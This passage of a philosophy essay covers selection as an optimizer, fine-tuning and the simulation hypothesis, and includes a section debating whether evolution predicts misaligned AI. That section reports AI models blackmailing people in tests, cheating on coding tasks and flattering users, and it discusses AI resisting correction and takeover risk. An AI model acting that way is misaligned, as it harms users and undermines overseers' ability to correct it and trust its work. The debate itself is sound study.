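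Although the mutation is useful, it usually disappears because it begins in one individual, who may leave no offspring through bad luck. The 6 percent figure is an approximation for small advantages in large populations, and the fuller formula gives 5.8 percent. In a population of a million, with one copying error per 100 million DNA letters, the same mutation recurs about once in 100 generations. If each occurrence has a 6 percent chance of spreading, the average wait for one that spreads is nearly 1,700 generations.

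Parts that depend on one another take even longer to evolve. Yudkowsky imagines a gene B that gives a 5 percent advantage only to animals that also have gene A. While 1 percent of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05 percent and its chance of spreading is 0.1 percent, so B usually won't spread until A is common. A programmer can write a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, because a person can plan for one part while making another.

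### Does selection maximize fitness?

Calling selection an optimizer suggests that some quantity keeps rising, and the obvious candidate is the population's average fitness. Let q be the share of the population belonging to some type, w the number of offspring each of its members leaves, and W the average over all types. The type's share in the next generation is

q′ = q × w/W

If each type's fitness w is fixed, the average fitness W can only rise or stay level. When half the population leaves 1 offspring each and half leaves 1.03, the average starts at 1.015 and climbs toward 1.03. John Campbell's *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference* (2016) quotes the statistician R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem, which equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness.

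But fitness often depends on what the rest of the population is doing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that some foxes breed less and so leave more rabbits for everyone. Restraint costs a fox 0.1 offspring, and every fox gains 0.5 × p, where p is the share of foxes that hold back:

| Share holding back, p | Restrained fox | Unrestrained fox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | (1.5 for a newcomer) | 1.4 |
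| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 0 | (0.9 for a newcomer) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The unrestrained foxes always do better than the restrained ones beside them, so they take over, and average fitness falls from 1.4 to 1. Biologists now generally read Fisher's theorem as describing only the direct effect of selection, and not changes in the conditions the animals create for one another.

Before the mid-1960s, some biologists nevertheless expected predators to restrain their breeding for the good of the group. *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism* (2007), another of Yudkowsky's essays, gives the condition under which such restraint can evolve. The fitness a fox loses through restraint, divided by the fitness its neighbors gain, must be smaller than the average relatedness between the fox and those neighbors. In the example above, relatedness would have to exceed 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. Yudkowsky also reports a simulation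 in which altruism reduced an individual's fitness by 3 percent and all-altruist groups were twice as fit as selfish ones. Altruists survived alongside selfish individuals in groups of 25 but died out in groups of 50.

In an experiment published in 1976, the biologist Michael Wade artificially created strong group selection in flour beetles. He kept the beetles in separate populations and repeatedly bred from those with the fewest adults in one line and those with the most in another. After nine rounds, the small populations averaged 20 beetles and the large ones 178, according to *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* (Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues, 2014). Yudkowsky writes that adults in the small populations had adapted to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae", rather than to restrain their breeding.

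Wade's paper only partly supports this. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Deep atheism and AI risk*, checked its table of averages and found that adults from the small populations ate eggs and larvae at lower rates than the unselected controls did. He found nothing about female larvae. But Wade explains that the averages hide differences among the small populations, some of which were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Goldsby and colleagues say that cannibalism was higher under selection for small groups, which fits some of Wade's populations but not the averages. The experiment therefore supports Yudkowsky's warning that selection may find solutions nobody hoped for. It also weakens his account of what happened, because laying fewer eggs is close to the restraint that he says never appeared.

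The biologist Alan Grafen defends a view of selection as maximizing the fitness of individuals instead of the average fitness of the population. He has derived mathematical links between changes in gene frequency and the choices of an imaginary agent who maximizes inclusive genetic fitness, which is success in spreading copies of one's genes through offspring and other relatives. The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Samir Okasha doubt that these links show that selection will produce the best available trait. The way genes are inherited can prevent it. Where malaria is common, people with one copy of the sickle-cell gene do best, but some children of two such parents will inherit no copies or two, so a whole population can never settle on the best combination. It is reasonable to call selection an optimizer because it reliably finds rare and intricate forms that spread genes well, but it isn't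 guaranteed to find the best form or to benefit the population.

Some theorists go further and compare evolution to learning. Campbell points out that the equation for q′ has the same form as Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, with a type's frequency in place of the prior probability and its fitness in place of the likelihood. Steven Frank, whose version of the equation Campbell uses, accepts the match but thinks it has contributed little to understanding selection.

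Richard Watson and Eörs Szathmáry make a more substantial case that evolution can learn. Selection affects how organisms develop, and development affects which new variants mutations tend to produce. If a lineage has often needed its front and hind legs to lengthen together, a way of developing that links their growth can spread, and later mutations will more often change both at once. The lineage can then adapt quickly to new conditions, provided they resemble past ones, much as a trained network handles new examples. This is learning in a reasonable sense, but it isn't foresight, because selection still cannot favor a change that is harmful now for a later benefit that no ancestor ever had.

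### Creatures who want other things

People don't usually try to maximize their inclusive genetic fitness, and before the twentieth century nobody had the concept. They use contraception and eat sweets that harm them. Yudkowsky describes organisms as "adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers", adapting a phrase from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. A taste for sugar and fat became common among our ancestors because calories were scarce. People with that taste today still enjoy sugar whether or not it leads to more descendants.

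*Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) explains why selection didn't produce animals that wanted to spread their genes. An animal without human reasoning can't work out that eating fat in the fall will help it survive the winter and breed in the spring. But if it enjoys fatty food, it will eat it anyway, because the pleasure comes right after the meal. When our ancestors later became able to plan, they planned how to get the things they already enjoyed. Selection works by small changes, so it could not rebuild the brain to replace all those desires with one explicit goal. As a result, a process that favored only the spread of genes produced people who love other things, including their children and the music of Bach.

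### The analogy with AI training

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply this to AI in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Companies train AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's numerical parameters to improve its score on some measure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the resulting preferences will be as hard to predict from that measure as the human love of ice cream was from selection for spreading genes. They consider it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences will match ours, and they expect an AI more powerful than people to kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its own preferences.

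Critics had questioned the analogy before the book appeared. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) addressed the idea that an AI's abilities might suddenly outrun its training, as human abilities seem to have outrun evolution. Pope estimated that a brain making two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution gets one round of selection. By his estimate, even if only a ten-thousandth of what people learn passes into culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution. He argued that this gap in speed explains the sudden growth in human abilities, and that AI training has no comparable gap. His argument is more about how suddenly an AI's abilities might grow than about what it would want.

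In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that, where motives are concerned, training an AI is more like raising a person than like evolution. A child raised where everyone considers it wrong to lend money at interest, for example, will very probably come to think so too. Their reason is that selection can change a brain only through the genome, which holds far less information than the brain and nothing that the animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of the network itself.

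This is a good objection to using evolution to estimate how far an AI's motives will stray, but it doesn't show that they won't. Children start their upbringing with inherited desires that a network may lack. And if several motives would lead to the same behavior, control over every parameter doesn't settle which one the training produces. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point about chatbots, which companies train until they sound friendly, whatever is going on inside. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could raise the same doubt about a coworker who brings cookies to the office. But we trust the coworker partly because we know a lot about what people want, and we have less of that background evidence for a new kind of AI.

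The two sides also disagree about the evidence from existing systems. Yudkowsky and Soares cite AI models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated on coding tasks or flattered users excessively. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behavior is rare and distinctly human, so it is poor evidence of alien motives. They are right about the motives, but when a model cheats on a task, its developers still haven't gotten what they wanted. Barnett and colleagues expect developers to correct such faults from one version to the next, as they have so far. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will fail once an AI is strong enough to resist correction, because the methods must then work on the first try.

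In *Counting Arguments and AI* (2026), SE Gyges compared the case for AI doom with a creationist argument. Creationists count the possible proteins, most of which don't work, and wrongly treat evolution as a single random draw from them. The proteins that detect red and green light in the human eye are about 96 percent alike, so evolution could produce one by modifying the other. According to Gyges, Yudkowsky makes the same mistake about minds when he stresses how many are possible and how few would share our values. Developers start from existing systems and train them largely on human writing, rather than picking minds at random.

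Gyges's comparison undermines the claim of "vanishingly unlikely" insofar as it rests on the number of possible minds. But the argument from human evolution doesn't depend on counting possible minds. Selection was never a random draw, and it still produced people who use contraception. Gyges accepts that careless developers could produce a dangerous AI, but thinks developers can find out what a particular training method does by studying it, without surveying every possible mind.

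## Design arguments about the universe: fine-tuning and simulation

Paley took the laws of optics as given and asked how the eye came to suit them. After Darwin answered that question, defenders of design turned to the laws themselves. The Philosophers' Magazine's *The Fine Tuning Argument Unmasked* describes how the biological argument declined while late twentieth-century physics allowed a new one to flourish. Selection is not an obvious alternative explanation for the laws, because nobody has observed a population of universes that reproduce and pass on their laws.

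One might suspect that the laws already contain the design of organisms in some hidden form, and that natural selection only brings it out. Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Life*, argues that they need not. Constructor theory states the laws of physics in terms of which transformations are possible and which are impossible. Under what Marletto calls no-design laws, simple materials such as water, light and small molecules can do only simple things, with limited accuracy. Laws that made bacteria form directly from such materials, or that steered mutations toward improvements, would not qualify. The argument then runs:

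1. If the laws don't supply the design of a cell, an accurate self-copying cell must carry a recipe that breaks the work into simple steps.
2. Cells wear out, so the recipe lasts only if something copies it and corrects the errors.
3. Correcting errors requires separate units, like the letters of DNA. If every intermediate value were allowed, nothing would mark a copy as wrong.
4. The cell can therefore reproduce by copying the recipe and using it to build the rest of the cell afresh.
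5. Selection can start with much cruder copiers, such as short strands of RNA, which are simple enough to form without a recipe.

Marletto concludes that natural selection is possible under no-design laws if they allow matter to store and copy digital information, and there is enough time and energy. This leaves open how probable life is, why the laws allow such information, and why the physical constants suit life. Fine-tuning arguments begin with the last of these questions.

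### The strong force and carbon

Fine-tuning is the claim that life is possible only if certain physical constants lie within narrow ranges. The argument from it compares likelihoods, as the argument from the eye did:

1. Pr(constants permit life | chance) is very small.
2. Pr(constants permit life | design) is much larger.
3. So the fact that the constants permit life supports design over chance.

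The strong force, which holds atomic nuclei together, is a standard example because it affects how stars make carbon. Two helium nuclei fuse into beryllium-8, which falls apart after about 10^-16 seconds unless a third helium nucleus hits it first. The reaction would produce too little carbon if the carbon nucleus did not have an excited state at a convenient energy. This is the Hoyle state, named after the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who predicted it. According to Lähde, Meißner and Epelbaum (2019), in *An update on fine-tunings in the triple-alpha process*, it lies 379 keV (thousand electronvolts) above the energy of three separate helium nuclei. If E is this gap, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant, the reaction rate contains the factor

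exp(−E/kT)

so a modest change in the gap changes the rate enormously. With a larger gap, a star must burn hotter to hold itself up, and it turns most of its carbon and oxygen into magnesium and silicon. With a smaller gap, it makes plenty of carbon but may make little oxygen.

Oberhummer, Csótó and Schlattl (2000), in *Stellar production rates of carbon and its abundance in the universe*, calculated that changing the strong force by more than 0.5 percent would destroy nearly all the carbon or all the oxygen in every star. People still quote this figure, but *Viability of Carbon-Based Life as a Function of the Light Quark Mass* (2012) points out that the model behind it is hard to connect to the accepted theory of the strong force, whose basic quantities include quark masses. The earlier simulations also tolerated a shift of only about 100 keV in the Hoyle state. Newer simulations, reviewed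 in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe* (Adams, 2019), still produce enough carbon when the state is 300 keV lower or 500 keV higher, though the range for oxygen is smaller.

The energy of the Hoyle state could therefore vary more than physicists once thought and still allow life, but a small change in the quark masses may shift it a lot. Lähde and colleagues estimate, using nuclear data that they admit are disputed, that changing the quark masses by about 0.5 percent could still rule out life based on carbon and oxygen. *Fine-tunings in nucleosynthesis and the emergence of life* (Meißner, Metsch and Meyer, 2025) puts the limit somewhere between 0.4 and 5 percent. In *Fine-tunings in radiative α-particle capture on 12C at astrophysical energies* (2026), the same physicists studied the next reaction, in which carbon captures helium and becomes oxygen, and found that the strength of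 electromagnetism could change by no more than 0.2 percent. That limit, however, comes from comparison with measured reaction rates in our universe, and a universe with different rates might still contain life.

Other universes might also make carbon without the Hoyle state. Adams and Grohs (2016), in *Stellar Helium Burning in Other Universes*, show that if beryllium-8 were stable, stars could accumulate it and make carbon later. So a narrow range around our constants does not show that life-permitting constants are rare overall. The philosopher John Leslie has a good reply. If a bullet hits the only fly on a large, otherwise empty stretch of wall, that suggests a marksman, even if flies cover the wall elsewhere.

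It is harder to say how small the probability in the first premise is. Suppose that life requires the strong force to be within 0.5 percent of its actual strength. If every strength from zero to twice the actual one were equally probable, the probability of that range would be 0.005. If the possible strengths went up to a hundred times the actual one, it would be 0.0001. With no upper limit, the strengths cannot all be equally probable, and physics does not set a limit. Lydia McGrew, who defended likelihood arguments against Sober, made this objection to fine-tuning with two co-authors in 2001. The second premise needs assumptions about the designer's goals and abilities, just as it did for the eye. Wanting life of some kind is a less specific goal than wanting a particular eye, but a designer with unlimited power could presumably sustain life whatever the constants were.

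### The firing squad

Sober once objected that the evidence suffers from an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone there to observe them. A fishing net with six-inch holes catches only large fish, so a catch of large fish is no evidence that the lake has no small ones. In the same way, nobody could observe constants that rule out observers. Given that we exist, the constants must permit life, whether or not anyone designed them:

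Pr(constants permit life | design and we exist) = Pr(constants permit life | chance and we exist) = 1

If these are the right likelihoods, fine-tuning favors neither hypothesis.

Leslie's best-known example suggests that an outcome can be evidence even for someone who could not have observed any other. A prisoner faces a firing squad, every marksman fires, and every shot misses. Suppose there are twelve marksmen and each would miss by accident one time in ten. The chance that they all miss by accident is 1 in 10^12, but the chance that they all miss is close to 1 if they agreed to spare the prisoner. The prisoner therefore seems entitled to suspect an agreement, despite being unable to observe the other outcome. Sober accepted that the prisoner's survival is not evidence of an agreement for the prisoner, although it could be for a bystander who saw the same shots.

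Jonathan Weisberg replied in *Firing squads and fine-tuning* (2005) that Sober had confused what an agent should treat as background information. The prisoner may assume from the start that a dead prisoner observes nothing, but not that the prisoner survived, because the two hypotheses give survival different probabilities. The fishing case differs because the net would bring up large fish whether or not the lake had small ones, whereas a squad trying to kill the prisoner would almost certainly succeed.

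Sober later agreed that the prisoner has evidence, but argued that fine-tuning is different because the prisoner was alive before the shots, whereas nobody existed before the constants had their values. This difference doesn't seem to matter. Suppose Jane learns that her doctor either decided to go ahead with the fertility treatment that produced her, or rolled two dice and went ahead only on a double six. Her existence has probability 1 on the first story and 1/36 on the second, so it favors the first, even though she didn't exist beforehand.

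In 2010 Weisberg raised a different objection, that once we know life exists, learning that it requires fine-tuned constants gives no further support to design. Darren Bradley answers in *Weisberg on design* (2012) that the existence of life supports design only if life requires fine-tuned constants. If almost any constants would have produced life, we would expect life even without a designer.

### Dice and many universes

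Chance is a better explanation for fine-tuning if there are many universes with different constants. Some of them will probably permit life, and observers will find themselves only in those. This leaves open whether fine-tuning is evidence that the other universes exist.

The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in 1987 that some versions of this reasoning commit the inverse gambler's fallacy. A gambler sees someone roll a double six and concludes that the player has probably been rolling for hours. The chance of at least one double six in a hundred rolls is about 94 percent, but the roll that the gambler saw had a 1 in 36 chance of being a double six however many rolls came before it. Roger White later extended the objection to every kind of multiverse. More universes make it more probable that *some* universe permits life, but they don't seem to make it more probable that *this* one does, and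 White thinks we must use the more specific fact. Suppose White feels sick. If Adam got drunk last night, it is more probable that someone in the room feels sick, but White still shouldn't take his own nausea as evidence that Adam got drunk.

In *Fine-Tuning in Cosmology*, a chapter of *Anthropic Bias* (2002), Nick Bostrom replies that Hacking left out the selection effect. Suppose the gambler has to wait outside until somebody rolls a double six. Once let in, the gambler does have reason to think there have been many rolls. Bostrom considers this closer to our situation, because we could not have observed a universe without life.

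Goff (2024), in *Is the fine-tuning evidence for a multiverse?*, sides with White and compares two versions of a story about sleepers. In the first, Jane wakes if any of an unknown number of players rolls a double six, so her waking is evidence of many players. In the second, each sleeper has a partner and wakes only if that partner rolls a double six, so Jane's waking is no evidence of how many other pairs there are. White and Goff think the second version fits our situation better, because if a different universe had been suitable for life, its inhabitants would have existed instead of us. Goff also imagines that Jane exists because a doctor rolled a double six before fertilizing one particular egg. She could infer that the doctor had made many attempts for that egg, but not that many other doctors were rolling for other eggs.

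This reasoning assumes that our universe could have had different constants. If its constants were essential to it, a universe with different constants would be a different universe, and more universes might raise the chance that ours exists. Goff argues that this objection fails under the best-known physical theory of many universes, which combines string theory with eternal inflation, the idea that space keeps producing new regions like ours.

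Even if White and Goff are right, the fallacy lies only in inferring many universes from fine-tuning. If physicists had other evidence for many universes, nobody should be surprised that some observers exist and see constants suited to life. Simon Friederich, who has examined the dispute, is sceptical that physicists will find such evidence.

### Could universes evolve?

The physicist Lee Smolin proposed in 1992 that universes undergo natural selection, and developed the idea in *The Life of the Cosmos* (1997). Cosmological natural selection works as follows:

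1. Matter that collapses into a black hole rebounds and starts a new universe.
2. The constants of the new universe differ slightly from those of its parent.
3. Universes whose constants lead to more black holes have more offspring.
4. After many generations, most universes have constants close to a local peak in the production of black holes, and ours is probably one of them.

Smolin's proposal has the heritable variation that the Epicurean hypothesis lacked, although universes don't compete for food or space. He argues that carbon and oxygen help clouds of gas cool and form massive stars, some of which end as black holes. Selection for black holes would therefore favor constants that also allow carbon-based life as a by-product.

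Unlike most proposals about other universes, this one led to a prediction that astronomers could check. If our constants are near a peak, most small changes to them should reduce the number of black holes. Neutron stars, the dense remains of exploded stars, collapse into black holes above a certain mass, so lowering that threshold would produce more black holes. Some nuclear physicists thought that the cores of neutron stars might contain kaons, particles that would soften the core and lower the threshold. Whether kaons form depends on the mass of the strange quark, which Smolin thought could vary without much effect on ordinary stars. Selection should therefore have set the quark's mass at a value that lets kaons form. By the estimates of the time, no neutron star should be heavier than about 1.6 times the mass of the sun.

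In 2010 astronomers reported a neutron star of 1.97 solar masses. Smolin then adopted a newer estimate that put the upper limit on neutron star mass at about 2 solar masses. The change was reasonable, because the limit had always come from nuclear physics, but it left less room for the theory. Later measurements gave 2.08 ± 0.07 solar masses for one neutron star and 2.35 ± 0.17 for another. The heavier star is about two standard errors above the revised limit. The original prediction has failed and the revised one is in doubt, though a better understanding of neutron stars could change the limit again.

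The cosmologist Alexander Vilenkin raised another problem in 2006. In the very distant future, empty space should occasionally produce black holes through quantum fluctuations, and a larger cosmological constant, which makes space expand faster, would produce more of them. Our constants would then be far from a peak in black hole production. Smolin replied that nobody can rely on known physics over such long times. More basically, there is no evidence that black holes produce universes or that universes inherit constants. Selection also could not explain why the first universe was able to reproduce.

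*The Beginning and the End* (Vidal, 2013) discusses a variant called cosmological artificial selection, in which intelligent beings help make new universes. The simulation hypothesis, that our world is a computation run by someone outside it, also brings back a designer, though not necessarily a supernatural one.

### Counting simulated people

Bostrom's *Are We Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) doesn't look for marks of design. It asks what share of people with experiences like ours would be simulated. In simplified form, let f be the fraction of civilizations like ours that become able to simulate their ancestors, g the fraction of those that choose to, and N the average number of such simulations that each of these runs. If every history contains about the same number of people, then

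share of people who are simulated = fgN/(fgN + 1)

Suppose that only one civilization in a hundred gets that far, that one in a hundred of those is interested in running such simulations, and that each of these runs a million. Then fgN is 100, and about 99 percent of people are simulated. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true, though he does not claim to know which: almost no civilizations reach that stage, almost none of those that do run many such simulations, or we are almost certainly simulated.

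The simulation argument assumes that a computer could produce conscious experience, and that without other evidence we should treat ourselves as randomly chosen from everyone with experiences like ours. Critics object that our estimates of computing power come from physics that might itself be simulated. But if our physics is simulated, they have already granted the conclusion, and if it isn't, the estimates apply to the real world.

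### Supposed marks of a simulation

Melvin Vopson, a physicist at the University of Portsmouth, argues more as Paley did. In *The second law of infodynamics and its implications for the simulated universe hypothesis* (2023), he claims that the information entropy of systems that carry information, roughly the number of bits needed to describe them, stays constant or falls over time. As evidence, he cites mutations in the virus that causes COVID-19, the way electrons arrange themselves in atoms, and the prevalence of symmetry in nature. He thinks the universe appears to compress its data, as a simulation would to save computing power. In 2025 he extended the idea to gravity, arguing that matter clumps together because a clump takes less information to describe.

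These findings have ordinary explanations. The most common mutation in the virus changes the genetic letter C to U, probably because enzymes in human cells edit its RNA. U was already the most common letter and C the rarest, so the change makes the mix of letters less even, which lowers its entropy. Physicists explain the arrangement of electrons with quantum mechanics and the repulsion between electrons. Even if gravity could be derived from information, that would not require a programmer.

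Vopson's hypothesis also predicts compression only if the simulators are short of computing power. Quantum mechanics would then be a strange choice of physics, because an exact description of 300 particles with two states each can require 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Quantum computers could avoid storing all these numbers, but simulators who had them would have less need for compression.

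In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza estimated the energy or power needed to simulate the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and the Earth as coarsely as observations of high-energy neutrinos allow. All three requirements were impossible or astronomically large, so he concluded that no universe with physics like ours could be simulating us, though he allows that one with very different physics could. His calculation is a good objection to simulating matter in detail. Bostrom, however, had suggested simulating brains and filling in the surroundings only when someone looks. Such a program could give physicists convincing neutrino readings without simulating any neutrinos.

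*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, by Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and colleagues (2025), argues that the universe cannot be a simulation, however great the simulators' resources. Gödel's incompleteness theorem and related results show that no algorithm can settle every mathematical question. The paper argues that a complete theory of physics would face the same limits, so some facts about the universe are beyond any algorithm and therefore any simulation. But a computer can run a system without being able to answer every question about it. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by simple rules. No algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, yet a laptop can run the game one step at a time. To exclude simulation, Faizal and colleagues would have to show that the step from one moment to the next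 depends on an uncomputable fact.

### A simulator compared with God

In *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers compares a simulator with the God of traditional theism. A simulator would have created our world, and might be able to change anything in it and find out anything about it. But it could be a natural being that evolved in its own universe, with limited power there and no interest in our welfare. Chalmers sees no reason to worship such a creator. The infant deity that Hume imagined making our world could easily be a simulator.

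A simulator is in one respect easier to argue for than a supernatural designer, because it would be a natural being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that inferring a human or alien designer is usually uncontroversial, and that objections mostly arise when the proposed designer is more exotic. If simulators are like our descendants, we can guess that they would be curious about history or want entertainment, and that they would build computers. These guesses supply some of the assumptions about a designer's goals and abilities that design arguments usually lack.

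The guesses don't help much to explain fine-tuning, though. Simulators who wanted to study their ancestors would presumably copy their own physics, including the strength of the strong force. We would then have carbon because they had carbon, and the constants of their universe would still need explaining. If their physics were very different from ours, they might have chosen our constants deliberately. But we would then know much less about what they could do and have less reason to think they resembled us.

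Under the simulation hypothesis, Hume's question about who designed the designer has a partial answer, because natural selection could have produced the simulators' minds, though not the laws under which they evolved. If someone simulated those laws too, the same question arises one level up. David Wolpert proved in 2024 that the levels could form a loop, in which we run the computer that simulates us. Paley would presumably have answered that a loop needs an explanation as much as an endless series of watches does.
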